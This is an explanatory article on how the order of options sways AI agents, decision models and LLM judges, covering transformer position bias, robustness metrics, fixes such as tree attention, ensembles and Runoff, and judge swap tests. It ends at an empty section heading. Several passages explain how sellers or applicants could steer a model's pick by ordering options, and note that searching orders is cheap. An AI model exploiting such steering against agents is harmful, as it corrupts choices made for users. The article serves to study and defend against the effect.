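# How the order of information changes the choices of AI agents, and how that can be exploited

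## When order should not matter, and why it does

An order effect is a change in a decision caused by the order of the information rather than its content. Both people and AI systems show order effects. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, may choose one product from a list and a different one after someone shuffles the list. This matters in practice now that companies use these models to build agents that search, call software tools, buy things and pass work to one another, often with nobody reviewing each step. Whoever arranges the list or controls which message arrives first can influence the result without falsifying any information.

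*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) defines order sensitivity as the extent to which a system's predictions vary with the order of the options when that order carries no meaning. The opposite is order invariance, which in its strict version requires every option to keep the same probability in every possible order of the options, and in its weaker version requires only that the final pick stay the same. A system that gives an option a 90% probability in one order and 60% in another fails the strict test, but passes the weaker one if that option wins in every order.

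The order of items in a finished list can affect a decision, as when an agent reads twenty search results at once. A position effect occurs when an item's place in the list changes how often the agent chooses it. Arrival order can also matter, because several tools may return results during a task and the agent may act on the early ones. The same results may appear in a different order in a later list. In a running system that adjusts itself after each outcome, earlier cases affect how the system handles later ones. Order also matters in training, because each example changes the network that the next example acts on.

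### A reasoner that ignores order

We need a standard to call any of this a fault, and probability theory provides one. Suppose an agent must decide whether a seller is honest. *Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom, 2014), a set of lecture notes for an MIT statistics course, defines the Bayes factor, or likelihood ratio, of a piece of evidence as the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The agent updates by multiplying its current odds that the seller is honest by this factor.

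Suppose an agent starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a seller is honest. A favourable report is three times as likely to turn up if the seller is honest as if the seller is dishonest, so it multiplies the odds by 3. An unfavourable report is half as likely to turn up if the seller is honest, so it multiplies the odds by 1/2. If the agent reads the favourable report first, the odds go from 1 to 3 and then to 3/2. If it reads the unfavourable one first, they go from 1 to 1/2 and then to 3/2. Either way the agent ends at 3 to 2, a probability of 60%, because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

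After one report, however, the probability of honesty is 75% on the first path and 33% on the second. An agent that acts at that point will behave differently in the two cases, even if its arithmetic is perfect.

Multiplying fixed factors like this assumes that the reports are conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether the seller is honest, learning one report doesn't change the probability of the other. Orloff and Bloom illustrate this with a die of unknown size, rolled twice. A 7 on the first roll makes an 11 on the second more likely, because it rules out dice with fewer than seven sides, but for any particular die the two rolls are independent. The assumption fails if the second reporter merely copied the first. The reasoner must then recalculate the second factor given the first report, or they will count the same evidence twice. The order still doesn't affect the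 correct answer, because the probability of receiving both reports is the same whichever one we consider first.

Philosophers call the general principle commutativity. Gardiner's *The Commutativity of Evidence* says roughly that if what you should believe depends on your total evidence, then how you acquired that evidence makes no difference. Many reasonable-looking procedures violate this principle. A simple example is a running average that moves the current estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new item. If the fraction is one half and the starting estimate is 0.5, seeing a 1 and then a 0 gives a final estimate of 0.375, while seeing the 0 first gives 0.625.

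- With 1 first, the estimate rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375.
- With 0 first, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625.

If the system says yes above 0.5, the same two facts produce a no in one order and a yes in the other. This happens because each new item dilutes the earlier ones. The last item has half the total weight, while the item before it and the starting estimate have a quarter each. Gardiner finds the same effect in people who split the difference with everyone they consult. Someone who begins at 0.5 and talks first to a friend at 0.1 and then to one at 0.9 ends at 0.6, but would end at 0.4 if they met the friends in the opposite order. Shrinking the step with each item removes the problem. If the first item moves the estimate halfway and the second moves it a third of the way, both orders end at 0.5, because the procedure now computes an ordinary average of the three numbers.

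Bayesian updating can go wrong in a similar way. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* models people who give too little weight to their existing beliefs with each new item, and predicts that late evidence will dominate their final estimates. Overweighting or underweighting the evidence itself does not have this effect if the distortion is the same for every item. In the seller example, suppose the agent takes the square root of its current odds before each multiplication, which pulls them toward even. The factors 3 and then 1/2 lead to odds of about 0.87, while 1/2 and then 3 lead to about 2.12, so reversing the order flips the verdict. The belief-adjustment model, a standard account of how people revise a judgment item by item, belongs to the same broad family of step-by-step rules.

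Human judgment can favor either earlier or later information. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* defines a primacy effect as a stronger influence of the first information on a person's final judgment, and a recency effect as a stronger influence of later information. *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference* (Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues, 2021) notes that experiments have found both effects in seemingly equivalent tasks, and treats the reason as an open question.

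### When order is information

Agents are sometimes right to be sensitive to order. If two messages sent a day apart give different prices for a flight, the newer one should count for more. The running average that did so badly above is sensible when the quantity being estimated changes over time. An estimate of a room's current temperature, for example, should give less weight to older readings. And if a search engine ranks its results by relevance, first place is evidence of quality, so an agent has good reason to favor the top results.

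Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, call an order task-preserving if shuffling it changes nothing that bears on the answer, and semantic if the order is part of the message. Shuffling the results of ten coin tosses tells a forecaster nothing new about the coin, but shuffling a chronology destroys it. Only failures on task-preserving orders count against a system. The difficult cases lie in between, where an agent has good reason to rely on rankings but someone with an interest in the outcome has tampered with the one it receives.

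### Why a transformer depends on order

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) in numbered positions. Their central operation, attention, scores the other tokens for relevance to each token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the tokens' contents in those proportions. The network repeats this over many layers. On its own, this process ignores order and would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same, so engineers add a position encoding. One kind subtracts a penalty from the score in proportion to the distance between two tokens. Another, the rotary encoding, rotates each token's internal vectors by an angle that grows with its position, so that the score depends on how far apart the tokens are.

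The other source of order is the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. Models that write from left to right use it because the later words do not exist yet. On a list of options it has a lopsided result. The network reads option B with option A already in view, but it has processed A without any sight of B, and swapping the two reverses their roles. (One remedy, tree attention, hides the options from one another.)

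*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the effect of the causal mask over many layers. Suppose there are three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token draws a third of its content from each position. After two layers, the first token's share is 61%, because its content now also arrives through the second token. After three layers, it is 79%. Wu and colleagues proved that in a network made only of attention layers with a causal mask, the first token's share tends to 100% as layers are added, whatever the text says. Penalizing attention to distant tokens counteracts this. If the penalty has strength $m$ and the network has $t$ layers, influence peaks about $t/(e^m-1)$ tokens back. The peak therefore moves toward the start of the text as layers are added and toward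 the end as the penalty gets stronger.

They then tested this on small networks. Each input held eight labelled items and a query, and the network had to return the label of the matching item. To rule out the effect of content, they put identical items with different labels in two positions, counted one label as correct, and then swapped which position held it. Any gap in accuracy between the two versions had to come from position. Although the training data favoured no position, deeper networks were more biased toward early items. Both kinds of position encoding reduced this bias.

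In real models, influence does not concentrate entirely on the first token, which Wu and colleagues acknowledged as an open problem. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, traced the discrepancy to residual connections, the shortcuts by which each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. These shortcuts preserve a token's own content, which favours the most recent tokens. Combined with the mask, they tend to produce a U-shape, with strong influence at both ends of the text and weak influence in the middle. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between predicted and measured influence fell from 0.62 to 0.09 once the theory included residual connections of varying strength. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the U-shape even in untrained networks with random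 weights, with or without the rotary encoding.

However, influence differs from accuracy, which depends partly on training. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was U-shaped, higher for answers at the start and end than in the middle, only when the training data tended to put the answer first or last. Practitioners call this pattern "lost in the middle". MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer whose assistant is more likely to find a phrase in a 30-page affidavit if it is on the first or last pages.

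The position numbers that cause unwanted order effects also help a model use order when it matters. Chlon and colleagues tried something close to deleting them on Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, by restarting the numbering at each worked example in the prompt. On a prediction task where the order of the examples meant nothing, variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21, while predictions became slightly worse. On a task where the first example had a special role, the prediction error (log loss) rose from 0.12 to 0.66.

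Which positions are favoured also depends on the model. *Position of Uncertainty* (Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025), a study of five languages, found that the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B favours late positions, so it isn't safe to assume that early items always have the advantage. The model's size matters too. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a large multiple-choice exam with every correct answer in slot A, then in B, C and D. With five worked examples in the prompt, the accuracy of a small model with 1.7 billion parameters fell by 56.9 percentage points when the correct answer moved from A to B. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the largest gap between slots was 2.2 to 8.1 points, depending on the prompt, but it reached 20.8 on Chinese questions. Models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected.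 These figures are averages over thousands of questions, and an average can stay the same across slots while individual answers change in opposite directions.

### Sensitivity and steering

Steering means using order to move a decision toward an option picked in advance. It works only on a system that is sensitive to order, but that sensitivity alone is not enough. The table shows three invented systems, each choosing among options A, B and C presented in all six possible orders.

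| Order of the list | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | A | B |
| A, C, B | A | A | B |
| B, A, C | B | B | B |
| B, C, A | B | B | B |
| C, A, B | C | A | B |
| C, B, A | C | B | B |

Agents X, Y and Z each choose among products A, B and C. X takes whichever is listed first. Y never takes C, and chooses whichever of A and B comes earlier. Z makes the same choice in any order. Someone selling C can get X to choose it by putting it first, but no ordering will make Y choose C, even though order affects Y's choice. Someone selling A can steer both X and Y by putting A first.

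Chlon and colleagues report a pattern much like Y's in a real model. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,200 exam questions, each with its eight worked examples in 16 random orders. The order shifted the probability of the correct answer. But when they averaged the model's predictions over the orders, it got 359 questions wrong, and it had answered 319 of those wrong in all 16 orders.

Even if some order would produce the choice an attacker wants, the attacker also has to know which one. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses a distinction by Liusie and colleagues between positional bias, a systematic preference for certain positions, and permutation sensitivity, which is any change in the answer when the order changes. An attacker who knows a system's positional bias can exploit it on questions they have never seen. A system whose answers shift with no visible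 pattern may be just as unreliable, but an attacker would have to test each case separately and would also need some control over the order.

Tests of either property need to account for randomness, because many models give different answers when run twice on the same input in the same order. A tester who ignores this will attribute random differences to order. Measuring steering also requires a comparison with the natural order, the one that occurs when nobody interferes. If Y would have received A, B, C anyway, the seller of A gains nothing by arranging it. Formal steering metrics include this baseline.

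The distinction matters for defence too. A designer can make the system itself invariant, like Z, or leave it as it is and always sort the items into a canonical order, a fixed arrangement such as alphabetical. Under alphabetical order, X and Y both choose A every time, and shuffling the input doesn't change their choice. But both remain as order-sensitive as before, and the seller of C could still get X to choose C by renaming the product so that it sorts first.

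## Decision models choosing from a list of options

An agent often has to choose from a list of options, such as which tool to call, which button to click, or which department should get a complaint. A language model can do this by writing out an answer, while a decision model reads a question with its options and returns a probability for each option in one pass through the network. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), the company TypeSafe AI opened early access to the best-known decision model, Jev, on 15 September 2026, and reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. OpenAI sells a similar service, the Decisions API.

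The order of the list usually comes from other software, such as a registry of tools or the layout of a web page. As *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) points out, Jev's own documentation warns that models tend to favour the first option. The documentation advises users to reorder the options and check that the answer stays the same. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues at Cornell University ran this check on ten decision models and then compared eight ways of fixing the problem.

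### Scoring a model over many orders

Suppose a question has three options, A is correct, and a model answers as follows.

| Order of the list | Answer |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| B, C, A | B |
| C, A, B | C |
| A, C, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |
| B, A, C | A |

Average accuracy is the share of orders in which the model answers correctly, here 4 out of 6, or 67%. Worst-case accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every order, so this question scores 0. The flip rate is the share of pairs of orders that produce different answers. Six orders make 15 pairs. The answers match only in the 6 pairs formed from the four orders that lead to A, so the flip rate is 9/15, or 60%.

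If the model also answers a second question correctly in all six orders, its average accuracy over the two questions is 83%, its worst-case accuracy is 50% and its flip rate is 30%. The accuracy drop is average accuracy minus worst-case accuracy, or 33 points. Retention is worst-case accuracy divided by average accuracy, or 60%.

The flip rate measures how often an accidental reshuffle will change an answer. Worst-case accuracy is closer to a measure of security, because it counts how often the model is still right when an opponent picks the order for each question to make it wrong. It doesn't show whether the opponent could get a particular wrong answer. In the table, only one order makes the model choose C.

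Ten options can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, which is too many to test, so Liu and colleagues tested each question in only as many orders as it had options. They chose the orders with a Latin square, a set in which every option appears exactly once in every position. With three options, only two such sets exist, the first three rows of the table and the last three. All the errors fall in the first set, so a tester who used the second would count the question as safe. Testing more orders can add errors but not remove them, so the worst-case accuracy measured on a sample of orders is always at or above the true one. To measure the gap, Liu and colleagues also ran 300 four-option questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, in all 24 orders. The worst-case accuracy of one open model, Kev 9B, fell from 65.3% with four orders to 61.0% with all 24.

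### What the ten models lost

On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options per question, the models' average accuracy fell by between 13.5% and 64.2% in relative terms. The most robust model, the 27-billion-parameter Mammoth, fell from 77.3% to 66.9%. Jev fell from 81.3% to 69.8%, and the OpenAI Decisions API fell from 56.2% to 35.1%.

Longer lists made the problem worse. CLINC150 is a set of requests to a digital assistant, each of which belongs to one of 150 categories or to none of them. Liu and colleagues tested 200 of these requests with 4 options each, then added more options to the same requests. The OpenAI Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy when it had 4 options, but 44.2% when it had all 151. Jev's accuracy drop grew from 0.5 to 17.0 points.

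Some of this growth comes from the measure itself, since a model has to stay correct in 151 orders when there are 151 options, but in only 4 when there are 4. The flip rate doesn't have this flaw because it compares just two random orders. For the OpenAI Decisions API with 151 options it was only 13.5%, yet an opponent who could choose among 151 orders could have removed more than half of the accuracy. Flip rates still rise with the number of options, though. Huang and colleagues turned the open language model Qwen3-8B into a decision model by reading the probabilities it gave to the option letters. One shuffle changed 4.7% of its answers with two options and 17.0% with twenty.

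Errors also accumulate when an agent makes several choices in a row. Mind2Web is a collection of recorded web tasks in which the model picks one of ten elements on the page at each step. Liu and colleagues looked at 190 tasks with at least five steps and counted a task as successful up to a given step only if every choice so far was right. Mammoth retained 88.8% of its average success at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth, which is close to the roughly 55% that would remain after five independent losses of the first size. By the tenth step, nine of the ten models were more likely than not to produce a different path when the order changed. The test gave each model the correct earlier actions at every step, so a wrong click never led to a wrong page, as it could for a real agent.

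Part of a hosted model's loss under reordering could come from repeat variation, the random differences between runs on the same input. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tencent, tested two versions of Jev on 1,700 difficult questions, eight times in the original order and then in eight different orders. Of the questions that Jev first got right, it later got 9% wrong at least once when nothing changed, and 27 to 28% when the order changed, so repeat variation explains at most about a third of the loss. It explains almost none of the loss for twelve open imitations of Jev, which lost 0 to 1.3% under repetition and 23 to 64% under reordering. The language model GLM-5.3-Flash lost 42% under repetition and only about 6 points more under reordering, so repeat variation could explain most of its loss.

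Jev lost correct answers when the order changed, but its average accuracy stayed within two points across the eight orders. When Song and colleagues reversed the lists, the newer version lost 113 correct answers but gained 120.

Neither group chose an option in advance and tried to get the model to pick it, so none of these figures is a target rate. There is some sign that this could work, because on about 400 of the 1,700 questions, Jev picked at least two different wrong options across the eight orders. An attacker who knew the question could search for a useful order. At the price in *Typed Decision Models*, 4.2 cents per million input tokens, trying a 1,000-token request in 151 orders would cost less than one cent.

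### Which answers flip

Huang and colleagues looked for the source of the flips by asking Qwen3-8B a yes-or-no question about each option alone, which gave scores that can't depend on order. They then compared these scores with the model's answers to 20-option lists. Shuffling the list changed more than a third of the answers when the top option had less than 80% of the total in the separate scores, and 7% when it had 99.9% or more. The probabilities from the list were little help in predicting this difference, since the model's average confidence in its top choice was at least 93% in both groups.

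Most flips moved the answer to or from one of the three options that had the highest scores when rated separately. But when the researchers left those three in place and shuffled only the other seventeen, 15.3% of answers still changed, compared with 17.8% for a full shuffle. The order of options that the model was very unlikely to choose therefore affected its choice among the likely ones, which a simple preference for the top of the list can't explain.

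### Eight fixes on one model

To compare fixes fairly, Liu and colleagues applied them all to the same baseline, a model with 1.7 billion parameters that they trained on 891,107 examples from 48 public datasets. They shuffled the training options so that the correct one was equally likely to be in any position, but the baseline was still sensitive to order. The table gives averages over seven test sets, except for the cyclic ensemble, which needed too much computation to run on the longest lists. A pass is one run of the network.

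| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy drop (points) | Cost of one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.9 | 10.4 | 1 pass |
| Prior correction | 67.9 | 12.5 | about 1 pass |
| Per-position temperature | 68.0 | 10.4 | 1 pass |
| Training on shuffled lists, twice through the data | 68.6 | 9.8 | 1 pass |
| Random ensemble, 8 orders | 68.7 | 3.5 | 8 passes |
| Cyclic ensemble, three test sets only | 60.5 (baseline 59.5) | 5.0 (baseline 12.4) | 1 pass per option |
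| Filtered ensemble | 68.5 | 0 | 14 to 32 times the tokens |
| Separate encoding | 60.5 | 0 | 1 short pass per option, plus 1 |
| Tree attention without retraining | 66.8 | 0 | 1 pass |
| Tree attention with training | 67.9 | 0 | 1 pass |

**Calibration.** The fixes that need the least compute adjust the model's output without changing the model. Prior correction asks 5% of the questions with the options in several orders, so that the effect of content cancels out, and averages what is left into a weight for each position. It then divides the option probabilities for every later question by these weights. Per-position temperature raises the probability at each position to a power set for that position, then rescales the results to add up to one. The designer fits the powers on questions with known answers.

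Neither correction helped, because both adjust every question in the same way. Suppose a model choosing between two options triples the odds of the option listed first on half of the questions, and of the option listed second on the other half. Averaged over all the questions, the two positions have equal weight, so dividing by the weights changes nothing. But whenever the model's preference between the two options is weaker than 3 to 1, its answer still flips when the options switch places. The baseline seems to behave like this.

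Prior correction increased the accuracy drop where data was scarce. On CLINC150, it raised the drop from 10.7 to 16.9 points. The method had to estimate 151 weights from 5% of the questions, which was only ten questions, and it then applied the errors in those weights to every question.

**Training on shuffled lists.** If a model has learned a position bias, more varied training might correct it. Liu and colleagues trained for two or four rounds on the same data, putting each question's options in a new random order every round. The accuracy drop fell only to 9.8 and 9.5 points, respectively. A control model trained for four rounds on the same fixed orders had a drop of 14.2 points, so shuffling helped, but the harm from repeating the data offset most of the benefit. Average accuracy on the three test sets unlike the training data also fell, from 59.5% to 57.1% after four rounds. Training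 takes two or four times as much computation, while each decision takes the same amount as before.

### Averaging over orders

Ensembling means giving the model the same question with the options in several orders and averaging the probabilities. With random orders, each doubling of the number of orders removed about 30% of the remaining accuracy drop, which was 7.0 points with two orders, 5.0 with four and 3.5 with eight. Averaging over every possible order would remove the drop completely, but would take too much computation for all but short lists.

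The cyclic ensemble chooses its orders more systematically. It moves the first option to the end, asks again, and repeats this until every option has been in every position. This cancels any fixed preference for a position. Zhang (2026) explains in *IJev* that the answer can still depend on the original order, because rotating a list never changes which option follows which, if the first is counted as following the last. The six orders of three options form two groups, the top and bottom halves of the first table above, and the ensemble averages over the group that contains the original order.

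Suppose the model in that table gives these probabilities on the first circle:

- 50% for A, 45% for B and 5% for C when the order is A, B, C;
- 30%, 60% and 10% when it is B, C, A;
- 20%, 35% and 45% when it is C, A, B.

The averages are 33% for A, 47% for B and 20% for C, so the ensemble answers B. If the list arrives in one of the other three orders, where the model always prefers A, averaging the picks or the probabilities will normally produce A. Ten options can be arranged in 362,880 circles, and a cyclic ensemble covers only one of them. This probably explains why, on MMLU-Pro, accuracy dropped more with the cyclic ensemble of up to ten passes (8.7 points) than with eight random orders (7.8 points).

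The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a popular version that also divides out a general preference for each label. This version cut the flip rate on two tasks with 20 options from 33% to 13.8% and 18.3%. On the report's largest test, however, the rotations were more accurate without this correction. Liu and colleagues found that the correction increased the cyclic ensemble's accuracy drop from 3.9 to 11.7 points on MASSIVE, another set of assistant requests, again because they had estimated it from too few questions. Pooling more data fixed the problem.

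A designer can make any of these methods invariant by sorting the options into a canonical order first. In the example, alphabetical order would always put the ensemble on the first circle, so its flip rate would be zero, but it would always choose B, which is wrong. Zhang's method, IJev, is meant to avoid depending on one arbitrary circle. It sorts the options by their separate yes-or-no scores, runs a cyclic ensemble, sorts them again by the result, and repeats this for 20 rounds before averaging everything. The incoming order never enters the calculation, so the flip rate is zero. Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy was between 0 and 1.8 points higher than AnyJev's for the five models tested, and the probabilities were noticeably better calibrated. But IJev takes 20 to 22 times as long as AnyJev. On one 20-option task, an 8-billion-parameter model needed 19 seconds per decision instead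 of the 0.05 seconds of a single pass, which is too slow for a model meant to make fast decisions.

The filtered ensemble saves computation by discarding most of the options first. In Huang and colleagues' version, Runoff, the model scores each option separately. Runoff keeps the smallest set of top-scoring options that has at least three members and at least 99% of the total score. It then ranks this shortlist by score, runs a cyclic ensemble on it, and averages the results. Neither the filtering nor the ensemble uses the original order of the options.

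How much this saves depends on the length of the shortlist. In Huang and colleagues' own tests with 20 options, Runoff was up to four times faster than the full cyclic ensemble. In the Cornell test on CLINC150, the baseline's separate scores distinguished the options so poorly that Runoff needed an average of 98 passes per question. The median decision took 2.8 seconds, compared with 0.04 for the baseline. Runoff is also less accurate on questions that need reasoning, because scoring options one at a time can eliminate the correct one. On MMLU-Pro, it was 1.5 points less accurate than the full cyclic ensemble with Qwen3-8B and 3.1 points less accurate with the open model Gemma 4 12B.

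A major advantage of Runoff is that it needs only ordinary API access to a model. When Huang and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the share of answers that changed when the options were shuffled fell from 13.2% to zero. For Jev it fell from 5.3% to 0.9%, and for a third commercial model, Mercury Decide, from 9.8% to 1.4%. The remaining changes are due to variation between repeated runs, since Jev and Mercury Decide can return different probabilities for identical requests. In an agent that operates a computer, Runoff raised the number of completed tasks from 21 to 27 out of 316 with one model and from 9 to 14 with another. These numbers are small, and the shortlist may have helped for reasons unrelated to order.

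Removing order effects corrects few mistakes. When Song and colleagues took a vote across Jev's answers in eight orders, accuracy rose by about one point. When all eight answers agreed, they were still wrong more than a third of the time.

### Hiding the options from one another

The remaining two fixes change the network so that an option's neighbours cannot affect it. Separate encoding is the more radical. The network turns the question into a list of numbers and turns each option into its own list without using the question. A small final component then compares the lists. *Jeva* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes a decision model built this way. A system can store the encoding of an option, such as a tool description, and reuse it for every request.

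Encoding the options without the question lowered accuracy by 7.4 points on average in the Cornell comparison. An option encoded this way can match the question's topic but not its details. Asked which item does not belong to the family of electromagnetic waves, the model picked X-rays instead of sound. It scored 44.4% on questions with a negation like this, while the baseline scored 68.0%. Training took about three times as long per step, and a decision with 151 options took 170 milliseconds instead of 41. Stored encodings would have reduced the decision time, but the researchers didn't use them.

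Tree attention lets each option attend to the question but not to the other options. It replaces the causal mask with the following rule, shown for three options. The model scores the options using the read-out token, a special marker at the end.

| A token in ... | can draw on the question | on option A | on option B | on option C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the question | itself and earlier tokens | no | no | no |
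| option A | all of it | itself and earlier tokens | no | no |
| option B | all of it | no | itself and earlier tokens | no |
| option C | all of it | no | no | itself and earlier tokens |
| the read-out | all of it | all of it | all of it | all of it |

The position numbers have to change as well. If the question fills positions 1 to 10, every option starts at position 11, as if it were the only one. The read-out token gets a position number after the end of the longest option. The network then performs the same calculation on option B whether it is first or last in the list. The read-out token takes a weighted sum over all the options, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

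Both changes are necessary. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (Amit, 2026) tested them separately and together on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. With ordinary attention, 8.3% of answers flipped. Hiding the options from one another reduced this to 3.8%, but the position numbers still revealed the order. Restarting the position numbers without hiding the options increased it to 12.2%. With both changes, 0.1% flipped. The rate also fell on two Qwen models, from 18.2% to 1.2% and from 7.2% to 0.7%, and accuracy on the main test rose slightly for both.

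Liu and colleagues reached the same conclusion with more test sets. Their model trained with tree attention matched the baseline's average accuracy of 67.9% and stayed at that level in the worst case, where the baseline fell to 57.5%. When they switched the trained baseline to tree attention without further training, it lost only 1.1 points of average accuracy. A few flips remain in practice because rounding errors can change with the order in which a computer adds numbers. This affected at most 0.06% of pairs of orders with the usual 16-bit arithmetic, and none with 32-bit arithmetic.

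The method made each training step take 20% longer. A decision with 151 options took 44 milliseconds instead of 41, but with long documents the median rose from 413 to 598 milliseconds. The method also requires access to the inside of the network, so customers of a hosted model can't install it and have to use something like Runoff instead. Networks that don't use standard attention require a separate version of the method.

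A deeper limit is that the model processes each option's text without access to the others. If the task is to pick the second-cheapest flight, for example, the question and a price of $400 aren't enough to tell whether that flight is the right one. Amit's design scores each option using only its own text and the question. The other options affect only how the scores are scaled into probabilities, so if flight A scores higher than flight B in one list, it does so in every list. In the Cornell design, the read-out token has access to all the options, so it can take the others into account to some extent. Amit found that ordinary attention did better on some groups of decisions, including some with many options, and suggests that it helps when the right answer depends on comparing options. Neither study detected a loss on average, but the test sets consist mostly of questions where each option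 can be judged on its own.

Tree attention also doesn't stop a seller from choosing a more appealing name or description. It protects only the part of the input that the designer has marked as a list of options. Within the question, which may include a long history of messages and tool results, earlier text still affects how the network processes later text. The whole list must also be available before the model starts. If an agent decides after two of three search results have arrived, tree attention makes the order of those two irrelevant, but the third is still left out of the decision.

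## Language models as judges of competing candidates

Developers often use one language model to judge the output of others. The judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one. Researchers turn thousands of these verdicts into rankings of models, and the same method can compare job applicants, essays or summaries. Most of these comparisons have no agreed correct answer, so a tester can't simply count the judge's mistakes.

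### The swap test

In a swap test, the tester shows the judge candidate A followed by candidate B, then the same pair with B first. As Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, the order can't change which candidate is better, so if the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong.

| Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | Outcome |
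|---|---|---|
| A | A | A wins consistently |
| B | B | B wins consistently |
| A | B | Reversal: the first slot wins twice |
| B | A | Reversal: the second slot wins twice |
| Tie | Tie | Stable tie |
| Tie in one order | A or B in the other | One-sided tie |

Lech Mazur (@LechMazur on X, 2026) published a benchmark in April in which models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, shown in both orders. Excluding unresolved cases, the median model reversed its decision in 45% of pairs when the order was swapped, and the worst, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, did so in 66%. A judge that tossed a coin each time would reverse half of them. Mazur created the benchmark after repeatedly seeing GPT-5.4 reverse its decisions in ordinary comparisons.

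On average, the models picked the first story 63% of the time and rated it 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale, although Mistral Large 3 favored the second. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest reversal rate, 20%, but it chose a winner in only 55% of the pairs, so a judge can look stable because it often declines to choose.

Two edits of one story are a hard test because they are nearly equal in quality, but judges also fail on other material. *LLMAdBench*, a September 2026 benchmark of chatbot answers that contain advertising, ran the swap test on eight judges and counted any inconsistent verdict as an error, including a change to or from a tie. The average error rate was 31.4%, and even the most stable judge's was 24.4%. Some of these errors may occur because judges' verdicts vary between runs even when the order stays the same. For this reason, *Judging the Judges* (2024) measures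 a judge's stability under repetition as well as its consistency under swaps.

### When order makes a model pick the worse candidate

A reversal can be harmless when two candidates are equally good, because a judge that has to name a winner might as well pick the first. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tried to separate such tie-breaking from distortion, in which the judge prefers one candidate but picks the other because of the order.

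Researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on two tasks. In one, the models picked the stronger of two résumés for a mechanical engineer, nurse, journalist or estate agent. In the other, they picked the better of two paint colours for a child's room, which avoids complications such as an applicant's name or gender. Both tasks had four tiers of quality. The researchers compared options from the same tier, using pairs in which neither option consistently won.

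The method relies on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At temperature 0, a model almost always gives its most likely answer. In the colour task, each model picked the same slot at least 98% of the time in every tier at this setting, which either tie-breaking or distortion could explain. At temperature 1, a model gives each answer about as often as its probability predicts, so weaker preferences can show up in its choices.

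Suppose a judge values aqua at 5 and sky blue at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. The first colour always wins, by 5.2 to 5.1 if it is aqua and by 5.3 to 5 if it is sky blue. Each colour therefore wins half the time over the two orders, and the judge looks indifferent. If a random amount, drawn uniformly between -0.4 and 0.4, is also added to the value of the first colour, sky blue wins 87.5% of the time when it is first and 37.5% when it is second. It then wins 62.5% of comparisons over both orders, which reveals the judge's preference.

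Yin and colleagues classify preferences by the share of comparisons that an option wins when both orders appear equally often:

| Type of preference | Share at temperature 0 | Share at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | about 100% | more than 50% |
| Fragile | about 50% | more than 50% |
| Indifferent | about 50% | 50% |

Six hundred comparisons of each pair at temperature 1 showed a statistically significant preference in eight of the twelve colour pairs and five of the twelve résumé pairs. Most of these preferences were small. Llama had the largest in the colour task, choosing hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time. At temperature 0, someone who wanted Llama to choose burgundy could still get that result nearly every time by listing burgundy second, the position Llama favoured in that tier.

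Burgundy is a worse choice than hot pink only by the model's own preferences. The method assumes that a favorable position helps both options equally. If being second helped hot pink more than burgundy, hot pink would win more often overall even if Llama had no other reason to prefer it. Because the researchers chose close pairs, their results show that distortion happens, but not how common it is among ordinary candidates.

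Which position the models favoured depended on the quality of the candidates. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini always picked the first of two résumés from the top tier and the second of two from the bottom tier. When choosing between colours, the larger Claude 4 Sonnet picked the first 91% of the time in the top tier and 2% in the bottom tier. An applicant trying to exploit this would want to be listed first among strong candidates and last among weak ones.

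With three options, some models favoured the middle. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle of three plain off-white colours. Claude 3 Haiku also favoured certain names, choosing "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although the researchers had picked names without obvious ethnic or social associations. Yin and colleagues know of no human counterpart to the middle preference, the name preference or the shift with quality, but they didn't give people the same tasks. All three models also favoured female candidates, though this bias was weaker than the effect of order.

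### Choosing the favourable slot

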